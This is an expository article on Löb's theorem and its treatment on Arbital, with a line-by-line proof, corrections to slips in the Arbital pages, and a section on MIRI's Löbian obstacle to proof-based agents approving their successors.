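# Löb's theorem on Arbital and the Löbian obstacle to self-modifying agents

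## What Arbital published on Löb's theorem, and what the theorem says

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Mathematicians ordinarily assume that whatever they have proved is true. Some formal systems can express this principle, "if there is a proof of X, then X", as a sentence of their own. The theorem is that such a system can prove that sentence for a given X only if it can prove X itself. Decades later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, applied the theorem to agents that build other agents or rewrite their own code. MIRI's researchers found that an agent acting only on proofs cannot, in the most obvious design, approve a successor that uses the same proof system. Arbital, an online encyclopedia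 with close ties to one of MIRI's founders, published a group of pages explaining the theorem.

### Arbital and its pages on logic

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed Arbital in 2014, and the programmer Alexei Andreev started building it with him in January 2015. In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev (2018) describes the plan as a better Wikipedia, in which each page would explain one concept and the software would arrange a sequence of pages to suit each reader. The founders most wanted to explain AI safety, but they thought a site full of AI safety articles, most of them by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance. So around April 2016, when Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined the team, Arbital turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. At its height, about a dozen regular users wrote a few pages a week. The company raised $300,000 that August, but the mathematics project was already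 faltering. In an earlier status post, *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev blamed the failure on a shortage of people willing to spend time writing good explanations. The team moved on to a platform for online debate and broke up in 2017, and by January 2018 Andreev was closing the company and handing its software to MIRI.

The pages stayed online after the company closed, but the site became slow and stopped accepting new accounts. In early 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public content into the forum's wiki, as the team reported in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

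Arbital's pages on Löb's theorem date from the summer of 2016. The main page, *Löb's theorem*, states the result in a few paragraphs for Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and presents it as "a problem of self-trust". One of its three child pages gives a proof. Another, *Löb's theorem and computer programs* (Sevilla Molina, 2016), restates the theorem as a question about a program that searches for proofs. The third, Sevilla Molina's *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, compares the theorem with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and derives each theorem from the other.

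Arbital also has several supporting pages. *Standard provability predicate* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) explains how a formula of arithmetic can express the existence of a proof, and *provability predicate* lists the conditions such a formula must meet for Löb's theorem to apply. *Provability logic* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) describes GL, a small logic named after Gödel and Löb, in which a computer can decide whether certain sentences about provability are theorems of PA. *An introductory guide to modern logic* takes beginners from the idea of a proof to the theorems of Löb and Gödel.

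The pages that carry a name and a date all name Jaime Sevilla Molina, with dates between 19 and 26 July 2016. Wolfram's *Jaime Sevilla*, a profile from its 2016 summer school, describes him as an undergraduate in mathematics and computer engineering at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid and a MIRI summer fellow. According to a MIRI newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's site, the fellowship was a training program run by the Center for Applied Rationality. It was not a research job, and Sevilla's *cv* lists no post at MIRI. He later co-founded the research group Epoch AI and is now its chief executive, according to Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*. His Löb pages are best read as a student's expositions, with no official standing at MIRI. He treated them as drafts himself. In October 2016 he taught a class on the two theorems, and in *Löb, Gödel and vice versa* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) he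 refers the audience to lecture notes on Arbital, asks for suggestions to improve them, and describes the site's logic articles as "mostly written by me". The pages do contain slips.

Arbital's Löb pages explain only the mathematics and don't discuss successor agents. Its material on agents is in two other pages, both by Yudkowsky. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016), last updated on 21 June, discusses the requirement that an agent approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. His example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good grounds to believe that it would try to win. For the technical work, he refers readers to two MIRI papers. *Tiling agents theory* (Yudkowsky, 2016), from 17 January, is barely more than one sentence long. It defines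 the subject as the theory of self-modifying agents whose successors closely resemble them, "like repeating tiles", and links to a paper and a Google search.

Neither of Yudkowsky's pages mentions Löb's theorem or sets out the obstacle that MIRI derived from it, and the Löb pages don't explain the connection either. Yudkowsky had already noted it in 2008, in a parenthesis in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, where he wrote that an inability to trust a proof system like one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". Patrick LaVictoire's 2015 primer, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, covers the many places where MIRI's papers use the theorem, and Sevilla Molina listed the primer among the references for his Wolfram project. The current LessWrong wiki entry on Löb's theorem makes this history harder to see because it combines Arbital's text with paragraphs about agents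 and the "Löbstacle" that are not part of the original Arbital page.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

A formal system consists of a rule for deciding which strings of symbols count as sentences, a set of sentences accepted without proof (the axioms), and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. The last sentence is the theorem proved. Arbital's guide illustrates this with a toy system whose sentences are the words in Webster's dictionary. Its one axiom is the word "break", and its one rule permits adding, removing or replacing a single letter. In this system, the list "break, bread, tread, trend" is a proof of "trend". A reader can check this proof without knowing what the words mean, and a computer can check proofs in serious systems the same way,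 line by line.

The sentences of PA are statements about the whole numbers. One of its axioms is that 0 is different from n+1 for every n, and one of its rules is that "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B". PA has no built-in vocabulary for sentences or proofs, but Kurt Gödel got around this by coding them as numbers.

A simple code assigns a number to each symbol and uses those numbers as powers of successive primes. If 1 stands for "0" and 2 for "=", the sentence "0=0" becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which is encoded as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Because every number splits into primes in only one way, anyone who knows the code can get the sentence back from 90. A proof is a list of sentences, so the same method can combine the sentences' numbers into one very large number for the whole proof.

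Proof checking is mechanical, so the relation "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y" is a computable relation between numbers, and PA has a formula for it, Proof(x, y). Putting "there is an x such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate. Logicians write it as a box, so □X is the arithmetic sentence that expresses "there is a proof of X in PA".

X and □X are different sentences, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from confusing them. "1+1=2" is about a sum, while "□(1+1=2)" is about the existence of a number with certain complicated arithmetical properties. Both are true, but X can be true when □X is false. In 1931 Gödel constructed a sentence A for which PA proves that A holds exactly when □A does not, so A in effect expresses its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that A is unprovable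 in PA, which makes □A false and A true.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence and its proofs are worthless. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sound system is always consistent, since contradictions are not true, but a consistent system can be unsound. An example is PA with the added axiom □(0=1), which expresses that PA proves 0=1. This axiom is false, but by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot refute it, so adding it produces no contradiction.

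PA can express its own consistency as a single sentence, "not □(0=1)". No single sentence of arithmetic expresses its soundness, but for each sentence X there is a reflection principle, □X → X, which means that if X is provable, then X is true. Together, the reflection principles make up the soundness schema, which amounts to full trust in PA's proofs. People who accept PA accept every one of these principles, but PA itself cannot prove them all.

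### The theorem

Löb's theorem gives the answer one sentence at a time:

If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

The converse is easy. If PA proves X, then it also proves "if P, then X" for any P, including □X. So PA proves the reflection principle for X exactly when it proves X.

Let X be "1+1=2". PA proves this sentence in a few steps, so it also proves □(1+1=2) → 1+1=2. The second proof doesn't use the assumption □(1+1=2), because once PA has proved 1+1=2, it can prove that any sentence implies it.

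Now let X be "0=1". The reflection principle is □(0=1) → 0=1, "if PA proves that 0 equals 1, then 0 equals 1". If PA is consistent, this principle is true, because PA does not prove 0=1. But PA proves that 0 does not equal 1, so within PA the principle is equivalent to "not □(0=1)", the sentence expressing PA's consistency. If PA proved the principle, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0=1 and would be inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore the special case of Löb's theorem in which X is a falsehood that PA can refute. The same example shows that a consistent system like PA cannot prove its whole soundness schema, because the schema includes this principle.

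If PA is sound, every reflection principle is true, including those PA cannot prove, so Löb's theorem does not show that proofs are unreliable. Sevilla Molina explains that PA cannot prove some of these principles because its axioms also hold in structures other than the ordinary whole numbers. These structures contain extra elements, called nonstandard numbers, that are larger than every ordinary whole number. In some of them, a nonstandard number satisfies the formula Proof(x, y) for the sentence 0=1, although it codes no real proof. In such a structure, □(0=1) is true but 0=1 is false, so the reflection principle for 0=1 fails. PA can prove only what holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so it cannot prove this principle.

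The theorem also answers the question that led Löb to it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence B that expresses its own provability, so that PA proves B holds exactly when □B does. Gödel's sentence, which expresses its own unprovability, is true because it is unprovable, but it is not obvious whether B is true, false or undecidable. Since PA proves the equivalence of B and □B, it proves □B → B, the reflection principle for B, and so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

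Sevilla Molina describes a program called ProofSeeker. Given a sentence X, it checks the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to see whether each one codes a proof of X in PA. If it finds such a number, it stops and returns "true"; otherwise it keeps going. ProofSeeker therefore halts on X exactly when PA proves X. Given "1+1=2", it eventually halts, though the number it has to reach may be immense. Given "0=1", it runs forever if PA is consistent, but no one could establish this by watching it run, because there would always be infinitely many numbers left to check.

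In this picture the reflection principle for X becomes the sentence "if ProofSeeker halts on X, then X is true", which Sevilla Molina calls L(X). L(X) is a sentence too, so one can hand it to ProofSeeker and ask whether the program halts. There are three possibilities:

- If PA proves X, ProofSeeker halts on L(X), because a proof of X needs only a short extension to become a proof of L(X).
- If PA refutes X, as it does "0=1", a proof of L(X) would yield a proof that ProofSeeker never halts on X, and with it a proof of PA's consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules that out, so ProofSeeker runs forever.
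- If PA neither proves nor refutes X, as with Gödel's sentence A, one might hope that L(X) is still provable, since it asserts so much less than X does. Löb's theorem removes the hope, and ProofSeeker runs forever here as well.

The theorem goes furthest beyond common sense in the last case. L(X) is only the claim that if the search finds a proof of X, then X is true. It does not assert that X is true or that anyone will ever find a proof, yet PA cannot prove L(X) without also proving X.

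## Following and checking the proof

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* opens with an argument that seems to prove anything. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus". We usually prove an if–then sentence by assuming the first part and deriving the second, so suppose that S is provable. Then "I am Santa Claus" is also provable, because it follows from S and the fact that S is provable. Whatever is provable is true, so "I am Santa Claus" is true. We have now derived the second part of S from the first, which proves S. S is therefore provable without the supposition, and the same steps show that "I am Santa Claus" is true.

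The self-reference in S is harmless, because arithmetic contains a sentence that works like S, with a claim such as "0=1" in place of the one about Santa Claus. The faulty step is "whatever is provable is true". Inside PA, that step is the reflection principle for "I am Santa Claus", which PA cannot in general prove.

The argument is a variant of Curry's paradox, which uses "true" where S uses "provable". The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* compares the two. In Curry's version, the step from "S is true" to S is valid, but the paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic because no formula of arithmetic expresses truth, so arithmetic has no such sentence. There is a formula for provability, so S exists and the argument must fail at a different step.

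Arbital traces the failure to the nonstandard numbers described in the previous section. In some structures, □X holds only because a nonstandard number codes a "proof" of X with infinitely many steps. This explanation cannot replace a proof of the theorem. Isaacson (2019) explains in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* that logicians know a structure with a nonstandard proof of 0=1 exists because Gödel's second theorem shows that PA cannot rule one out.

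### What the proof needs

The formal proof relies on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. For all sentences A and B:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

The first condition holds because any proof of A has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. The second holds because a proof of A → B, followed by a proof of A and then the line B, is a proof of B, and PA can show that this always works. The third condition is the first one carried out inside PA, so PA proves that whenever A has a proof, □A has one too.

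Arbital names all three derivability conditions after Hilbert and Bernays (misspelling Bernays). According to *A note on derivability conditions* (2019), the first two are theirs and the third is Löb's.

The third is by far the hardest to establish. Isaacson spends a whole lecture on it, and suspects a gap at a crucial point in the best-known detailed treatment, which takes up 34 pages of George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability*. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) have since reported a complete proof of Gödel's second theorem in the proof checker Lean. The proof covers PA and some weaker systems, and it constructs a provability predicate that meets the conditions.

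The other ingredient is the diagonal lemma, which supplies the self-reference. For every formula C(x) about a number x, there is a sentence B such that PA proves "B holds exactly when C is true of B's own code number". The construction of B uses a computable function d. If n is the code of a formula about x, then d(n) is the code of the sentence obtained by replacing x with the number n. Now let H(x) be the formula "C is true of d(x)", let h be the code of H(x), and let B be the sentence H(h). Then B expresses that C is true of d(h), which is the code of H(h), and H(h) is B itself.

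For Löb's theorem, C(x) is the formula "if the sentence with code x is provable, then X". The lemma then gives a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → X), where ↔ means "exactly when". The equivalence must be provable in PA, not just true, because the proof below uses it as a theorem of PA.

### The proof, line by line

Suppose that PA proves □X → X. Then PA proves every sentence in the middle column.

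| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → X) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → X) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → X)) | line 2 and condition 1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → X) | line 3 and condition 2 |
| 5 | □(□S → X) → (□□S → □X) | condition 2 |
| 6 | □S → (□□S → □X) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □S → □□S | condition 3 |
| 8 | □S → □X | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □X → X | **the hypothesis** |
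| 10 | □S → X | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | S | line 10 and the other half of line 1 |
| 12 | □S | line 11 and condition 1 |
| 13 | X | lines 10 and 12 |

Arbital's formal proof takes the same steps in a more compressed form, and it is correct.

The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9. Lines 1 to 8 hold for any X, including "0=1". Without the hypothesis, the Santa Claus argument is valid only up to line 8, which is the claim that if S is provable, then "I am Santa Claus" is provable. PA needs line 9 to get from there to "I am Santa Claus" itself. If PA can prove line 9, the rest of the argument is valid and proves X.

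### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Now let X be "0=1". PA refutes 0=1, so "□S → 0=1" is equivalent to "not □S", and line 1 makes S equivalent to its own unprovability, which means S is Gödel's sentence. Line 8 becomes "if PA proves S, then PA proves 0=1". Its contrapositive is "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove S", which is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, proved inside PA.

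Line 9, the reflection principle for "0=1", again amounts to PA's consistency. If PA proves it, line 10 gives "not □S", line 11 gives S, and line 12 gives □S, which contradicts line 10. Line 13 is then 0=1. So if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### A predicate that meets the conditions and has nothing to do with proof

The table uses nothing about □ except the three conditions and the diagonal lemma. Arbital correctly notes that Löb's theorem therefore holds for any predicate that meets the conditions, "such as the verum predicate x=x", but it should give this point more than one line.

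We can read □A as "the code of A is equal to itself". PA proves this for every sentence A, so all three conditions hold trivially. The reflection principle for X becomes "if a certain number equals itself, then X", which is equivalent to X. Löb's theorem becomes "if PA proves X, then PA proves X", and Gödel's second theorem becomes "if PA is consistent, it does not prove that the code of '0=1' differs from itself", so neither result concerns what PA can prove about proofs.

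So the conditions are enough to prove the theorem but not to define provability. Isaacson traces this to condition 1, which requires PA to prove □A for every theorem A but also allows PA to prove □A for other sentences.

One remedy is to require the other direction too, so that PA proves □A exactly when it proves A. Visser (2018), in *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb*, calls this the Kreisel condition. It excludes x=x, since PA proves that the code of "0=1" equals itself but does not prove 0=1. It also excludes some genuine provability predicates. PA with the added axiom □(0=1), the consistent but unsound system from the previous section, proves that 0=1 is provable in PA and therefore in the system itself, but it does not prove 0=1. Its standard provability predicate, defined from its own proofs, therefore fails the Kreisel condition.

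Visser also gives predicates that meet Kreisel's condition but not Löb's. The formula □ is about proofs because it is built from Proof(x, y), which describes proof checking. The three conditions state only the properties of □ that Löb's argument needs.

### From Gödel's theorem back to Löb's

Sevilla Molina also derives Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few lines. The argument covers any suitable theory T, and PA serves as the example here. ¬X means "not X", and PA+¬X is PA with ¬X as an extra axiom. If PA proves □X → X, then it also proves ¬X → ¬□X, so PA+¬X proves ¬□X, meaning that X is unprovable. PA+¬X also refutes X, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Therefore PA proves X.

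The conclusion is right, but the appeal to Gödel's theorem has a gap. By that theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. But □ refers to proofs in PA, so PA+¬X has proved something about PA rather than about itself.

The difference matters if, for example, we add to PA the axiom ¬□(0=1), which expresses that PA is consistent. All the axioms of the new system are true, so it is consistent. Yet it refutes 0=1 and proves ¬□(0=1), the combination that the page treats as a sign of inconsistency. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the new system proves PA's consistency, not its own.

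The missing step is that PA proves X exactly when PA+¬X proves a contradiction. If PA proves X, then PA+¬X proves both X and ¬X. Conversely, one can rewrite any proof of a contradiction in PA+¬X as a proof in PA of "if ¬X, then 0=1", and X follows. Both conversions are mechanical, and PA can prove that they always work. So PA proves □X ↔ □′(0=1), where □′ means provability in PA+¬X.

PA+¬X proves ¬□X, so by the equivalence it also proves ¬□′(0=1), which states its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA+¬X is therefore inconsistent, and by the equivalence again, PA proves X.

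According to Isaacson's lecture notes, Gödel's theorem for PA alone yields Löb's theorem only for sentences that PA refutes. For an undecidable X, one has to apply Gödel's theorem to PA+¬X, which is a different system for each X. The notes leave the derivation as an exercise.

The third case on Sevilla Molina's page about computer programs needs the same repair. In that case, X is undecidable and ProofSeeker, the program that searches for proofs, receives the reflection principle for X. Sevilla Molina argues that if PA proved the principle, PA could not consistently prove ¬X, "and thus" PA would prove X. That doesn't follow, because PA may prove neither X nor ¬X, which is what it means for X to be undecidable. The sound version again adds ¬X as an axiom, shows that PA+¬X would prove its own consistency, and concludes that PA proves X, which contradicts the assumption that X is undecidable.

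### Two smaller slips

Arbital's main page concludes that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove the reflection principle for S when S is false. (S here is any sentence, not the special one in the proof.) Consistency guarantees this only when PA *refutes* S, because a consistent system cannot both prove and refute the same sentence. But a consistent system can prove a false sentence that it doesn't refute. For example, PA with the added axiom □(0=1) is consistent and proves this false axiom, so it also proves the reflection principle for it.

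The Open Logic Project's textbook section *Löb's Theorem* (2026) gives the correct condition: if a theory does not prove a sentence, it does not prove the reflection principle for that sentence. The Arbital page's claim is true for PA because PA is sound, meaning that it proves nothing false, but soundness is a stronger assumption than consistency. The page also omits true but unprovable sentences, such as Gödel's, whose reflection principles PA cannot prove either.

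The other slip is on the programs page, which states that constructing a reflection principle "requires a quine". A quine is a program that prints its own source code, and the diagonal lemma is its counterpart in logic. But the principle □X → X contains only X and the code number of X. It does not refer to itself, and anyone who has the formula for □ can write it down directly. Isaacson's definition does not use the diagonal lemma, which is needed only to construct the special sentence S on the first line of the proof. Readers who believe the page may conclude that Löb's theorem concerns a few odd self-referential sentences, when it covers the reflection principle for every sentence of arithmetic.

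### Misreadings to test for

A common mistake is to confuse the reflection principle □X → X with X itself. The principle is true when X is "0=1", even though "0=1" is false, so its truth is no evidence for X. Löb's theorem requires a *proof* of the principle.

The LessWrong wiki entry on Löb's theorem suggests that anyone who wants to prove P can "just assume that P is provable" and try to show that P follows. This advice is sound as long as the derivation uses only PA's axioms and the assumption □P. It is easy to misuse because "provable sentences are true" feels like common sense, but that is the reflection principle, and adding it would let the method prove 0=1.

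Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* contains a puzzle about a subtler version of the mistake. By the deduction theorem of ordinary logic, if we can prove F by assuming H, then H → F is a theorem. Löb's theorem gets us from □C → C to C, so apparently (□C → C) → C is a theorem for every C. By elementary logic, this implies "if C is not provable, then C". If C is 2=1, which has no proof, it would follow that 2=1.

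The error is that Löb's theorem starts from a proof of □C → C, while the deduction theorem needs a derivation that only assumes it. In the table, such a derivation fails at line 12. If □X → X is only assumed, lines 1 to 11 still hold, but line 11 depends on the assumption. Line 12 applies condition 1, which covers only what PA proves without added assumptions. When X is "0=1", for example, the assumption is equivalent to the consistency of PA, and S is Gödel's sentence. S follows from the assumption, but PA alone does not prove S, so condition 1 does not give □S.

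PA does prove □(□X → X) → □X, which has a box around the hypothesis and another around the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Löb established this version too. One can get it by applying his theorem to the sentence itself, called L here. Assume □L and □(□X → X). Condition 3 gives □□(□X → X), and with □L and condition 2 this gives □□X. From □(□X → X) and □□X, condition 2 gives □X. So PA proves □L → L, and by Löb's theorem it proves L.

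The remaining confusion is between "PA proves" and "it is true that". Arbital's main page slips into it by writing the symbol for "PA proves" inside the very sentences that it calls unprovable. An exercise in the Open Logic textbook is a good test, because it asks when each of four similar-looking statements holds. For PA the answers are:

| Statement | When it holds |
|---|---|
| If PA proves X, then PA proves □X | always, by condition 1 |
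| PA proves X → □X | for some X, including every sentence of the form □Y |
| If PA proves □X, then PA proves X | always, because PA is sound |
| PA proves □X → X | only when PA proves X, by Löb's theorem |

The second statement fails when X is the sentence expressing PA's consistency. That sentence is true but PA doesn't prove it, so X → □X is false, and PA proves nothing false. The last two statements are the easiest to mix up. The third is a fact about PA that people establish from outside PA by relying on its soundness. The fourth would require PA to prove the corresponding sentence from its own axioms.

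## How the theorem stops a proof-based agent from trusting its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 MIRI paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They treated self-modification as a special case of building another agent, because an agent that rewrites its own code in effect builds a successor on the same hardware and hands control to it. The question is then what the first agent must prove before it may build the second.

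### The agents and the registers

The agents in the paper have a goal G, which every outcome either meets or fails to meet, and a proof system T. We can think of T as PA with extra axioms that describe the agent's surroundings and the effects of its actions. An agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves G, and otherwise does nothing.

In the paper's example, the agent can write to two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. It earns $20 if it sets them to two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, gets nothing if it leaves them untouched, and loses $1,000 if it writes anything else. Guessing would lose money on average unless it were right more than 98% of the time. An agent that has proved that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12 can safely write 2 and 6.

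Instead of solving the problem itself, this agent, A1, can build a second agent, A0, with the same goal, proof system and rule for acting, and leave the registers to A0. The sum is too easy to be worth delegating, but it stands in for problems that A1 lacks the time or skill to solve. Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 must first prove that A0 will leave the registers either correct or untouched, since leaving them untouched does no harm.

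### The missing step

A1 can read A0's code. It finds a part that searches for proofs, a part that checks them, and an instruction that writes to the registers only after the checker has accepted a proof. Let W(m, n) be the sentence "writing m and n achieves G", and let □ stand for provability in T. From the code, A1 can prove:

For all m and n, if A0 writes m and n, then □W(m, n).

It can also prove that the registers stay untouched if A0 writes nothing. But what it needs is:

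For all m and n, if A0 writes m and n, then W(m, n).

The first statement is that A0 has *proved* its numbers correct, and the second is that they *are* correct. To infer the second from the first, A1 needs □W(m, n) → W(m, n), the reflection principle for W(m, n). The people who built A1 make the same inference about A1 because they trust T, but A1 has to make it inside T.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □W(2, 6) → W(2, 6), then T proves W(2, 6). So A1 can endorse A0's proof that 2 and 6 are correct only if A1 can already prove that they are, in which case it could have written them itself instead of delegating the choice to A0.

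Wrong answers are harder for A1 to deal with. The numbers 3 and 5 have the right sum, but their product is 15, so A1 can easily refute W(3, 5). To approve A0, A1 must also prove that A0 won't write 3 and 5. All A1 knows from the code is that A0 writes only numbers it has proved correct, so A1 would have to show that T does not prove W(3, 5). But that would also prove T consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out unless T is inconsistent. If T did prove the reflection principle for every pair of numbers, then by Löb's theorem it would prove W(3, 5) as well as W(2, 6), and A1 would be allowed to write 3 and 5 and lose $1,000.

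Since A0 is a program, A1 could instead work through A0's whole computation, see that it writes 2 and 6, and check those numbers. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because T can prove the result of any finished computation, but A1 would have to do all of A0's work.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule out this option with the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent has to approve its successor without predicting its exact actions, as in the Deep Blue example. In the paper's formalism, A1 may reason about A0's actions only in general terms, such as "for every action that A0 takes". An agent that had to check each of its successor's actions in advance could never build a successor that found solutions the agent could not find itself.

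### The descending chain

A1 can still approve a successor with a weaker proof system. Let T+1 be T with the reflection principles for T added as axioms, T+2 be T+1 with the reflection principles for T+1 added, and so on. If T is sound, all these systems are sound. The reflection principles for T have the form "for all n, if T proves X(n), then X(n)". The agent needs the "for all n" because its missing step is about all m and n.

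An agent that uses T+1 has the missing step as an axiom if its successor uses T, but Löb's theorem blocks the step again if the successor also uses T+1. An agent that starts with PA+3 can therefore build a successor with PA+2, which can build one with PA+1, which can build one with PA. The last successor can approve only agents whose systems are weaker than PA.

Starting with a stronger system does not remove the limit. T+ω combines the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. It can prove the reflection principles for each T+n, because they are axioms of the next system up, but it cannot prove all of its own. So an agent with T+ω must give its successor T+n for some particular n. It can choose any n, however large, but the chain then has only n steps left. The symbol ω stands for the first infinite ordinal. The ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, to ω+1 and far beyond, but every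 descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every starting point gives a finite chain.

When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was assessing MIRI's work in 2016, an anonymous reviewer suggested that a very long chain of successors might be good enough, since agents could produce new agents "up to any finite depth" by repeatedly adding reflection axioms. MIRI's Nate Soares replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that this helps "in a sense" but misses the purpose of the research. The researchers saw the obstacle as a symptom of a wider failure of the best available models of abstract reasoning, which could not handle self-reference. Soares explained that they weren't trying to run arithmetical agents, so their problem was not a reluctance to pick a big number.

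Each step down the chain also loses mathematical strength, and Goodstein sequences show how much. To build the sequence that starts with 4, we write 4 in powers of 2, as 2², replace every 2 with a 3 to get 3³ = 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. We then write 26 in powers of 3, as 2×3² + 2×3 + 2, replace every 3 with a 4 to get 42, and subtract 1 to get 41. (Large exponents must also be written in powers of the same base.) The next terms are 60, 83 and 109. The sequence keeps growing for a very long time, but it eventually falls to 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

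Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. PA can prove it for each starting number separately. It can even prove that, for every n, there is a PA proof that the sequence from n reaches 0. But it cannot infer from this that, for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0, the same step A1 was missing. In PA+1 that step is an axiom, so PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem.

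When agents improve themselves under this design, each successor can prove less than the agent that built it. Suppose G requires a program that computes the Goodstein sequence from any number a user enters and always halts. An agent using PA+1 can prove that the obvious program qualifies and then write it. Its successor, using PA, cannot prove this, so it does nothing.

### What the derivation shows about real agents

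Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state in a footnote that their model is not a design for a working AI. Yudkowsky (2013) called the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" when he announced it on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He defended it by comparing it to a method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a method is a long way from Deep Blue, but he argued that someone who cannot describe even that method is confused about chess and has no hope of building a practical chess computer.

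The case for using proofs rests on how many times an AI might rewrite itself. In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein, a Bristol University researcher who had attended MIRI's workshops, called the agent that acts only on proofs a "toy model", but argued that an AI that rewrites itself billions of times must keep the risk of failure tiny at almost every step. With a billion rewrites, a risk of one in 100 billion each time would leave a 99% chance that none of them goes wrong. Experiments cannot establish a risk that low for a system whose future powers nobody can yet simulate. Yudkowsky added that the risks of separate tests accumulate over many rewrites, whereas any number of proofs from true axioms will all have true conclusions.

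Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that safety proofs were necessary or feasible. In the comments on Yudkowsky's announcement, he suggested using a martingale, a kind of random process from probability theory. Fallenstein worked out how this could work, using a number between 0 and 1 to measure the quality of the AI, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. If no rewrite lowers the expected value of this number, the chance of never reaching 0 is at least the number's present value, however many rewrites follow. This allows some risk at every step. Fallenstein objected that the proposal restates the requirement without explaining how an AI could meet it. Steinhardt answered that a good restatement can suggest new approaches.

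The two argued again later in 2013, in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. Steinhardt pointed out that engineers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no general method can settle such questions for all programs. An AI can choose its own modifications, so it could keep to those that are easy to analyse, or require a proof of safety for every change. He thought little would be lost if this meant rejecting some safe changes that couldn't be proved safe.

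Fallenstein replied that MIRI's problem begins with requiring a safety proof for each change. The obstacle arises even with the most ordinary successor, one that also requires a safety proof for each change, so it doesn't depend on programs being too strange to analyse. To approve that successor, the AI has to infer that changes are safe from the fact that the successor will have proved them safe. Steinhardt relied on the same inference when he concluded that his proposed AI would be safe. The AI can't avoid the inference by studying all its descendants in detail, because the millionth will use design principles that only much smarter agents understand.

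Fallenstein was right about the logic, but Steinhardt's first suggestion is stronger than this reply implies. In the register example, A1 could build a version of A0 that adds and multiplies its two numbers and writes them only if the results are 8 and 12. A1 can prove from the code that whatever this successor writes is correct. It does not need to know which numbers they will be, so it respects the Vingean principle, and it does not need to trust any of A0's proofs, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. This works because a short calculation can check the answer, but no short calculation can check whether a new AI design will serve a goal in every situation it may meet. To judge a design, the successor has to reason more generally, and its parent has to trust that reasoning.

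It is an open question how often a real AI would be in the second position, and MIRI had no example. Steinhardt complained that every concrete case he knew from his work on AI and verification suggested that an AI would not be in it. Fallenstein conceded that nobody could write down a self-rewriting, generally intelligent AI that ran into the obstacle, but said this was only because nobody could write down any generally intelligent AI.

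Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to all proof-based agents. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book first released in 2014, Hibbard (2015) argues that AI succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that an agent that insists on proof is too inefficient to behave intelligently. He also calls logical certainty "an illusion". He argues that a proof about the outside world is no safer than a statistical estimate, because it depends on assumptions about what the agent is likely to observe and whether its memory is reliable. For instance, A1's proof that 2 and 6 will earn $20 holds only if the registers work.

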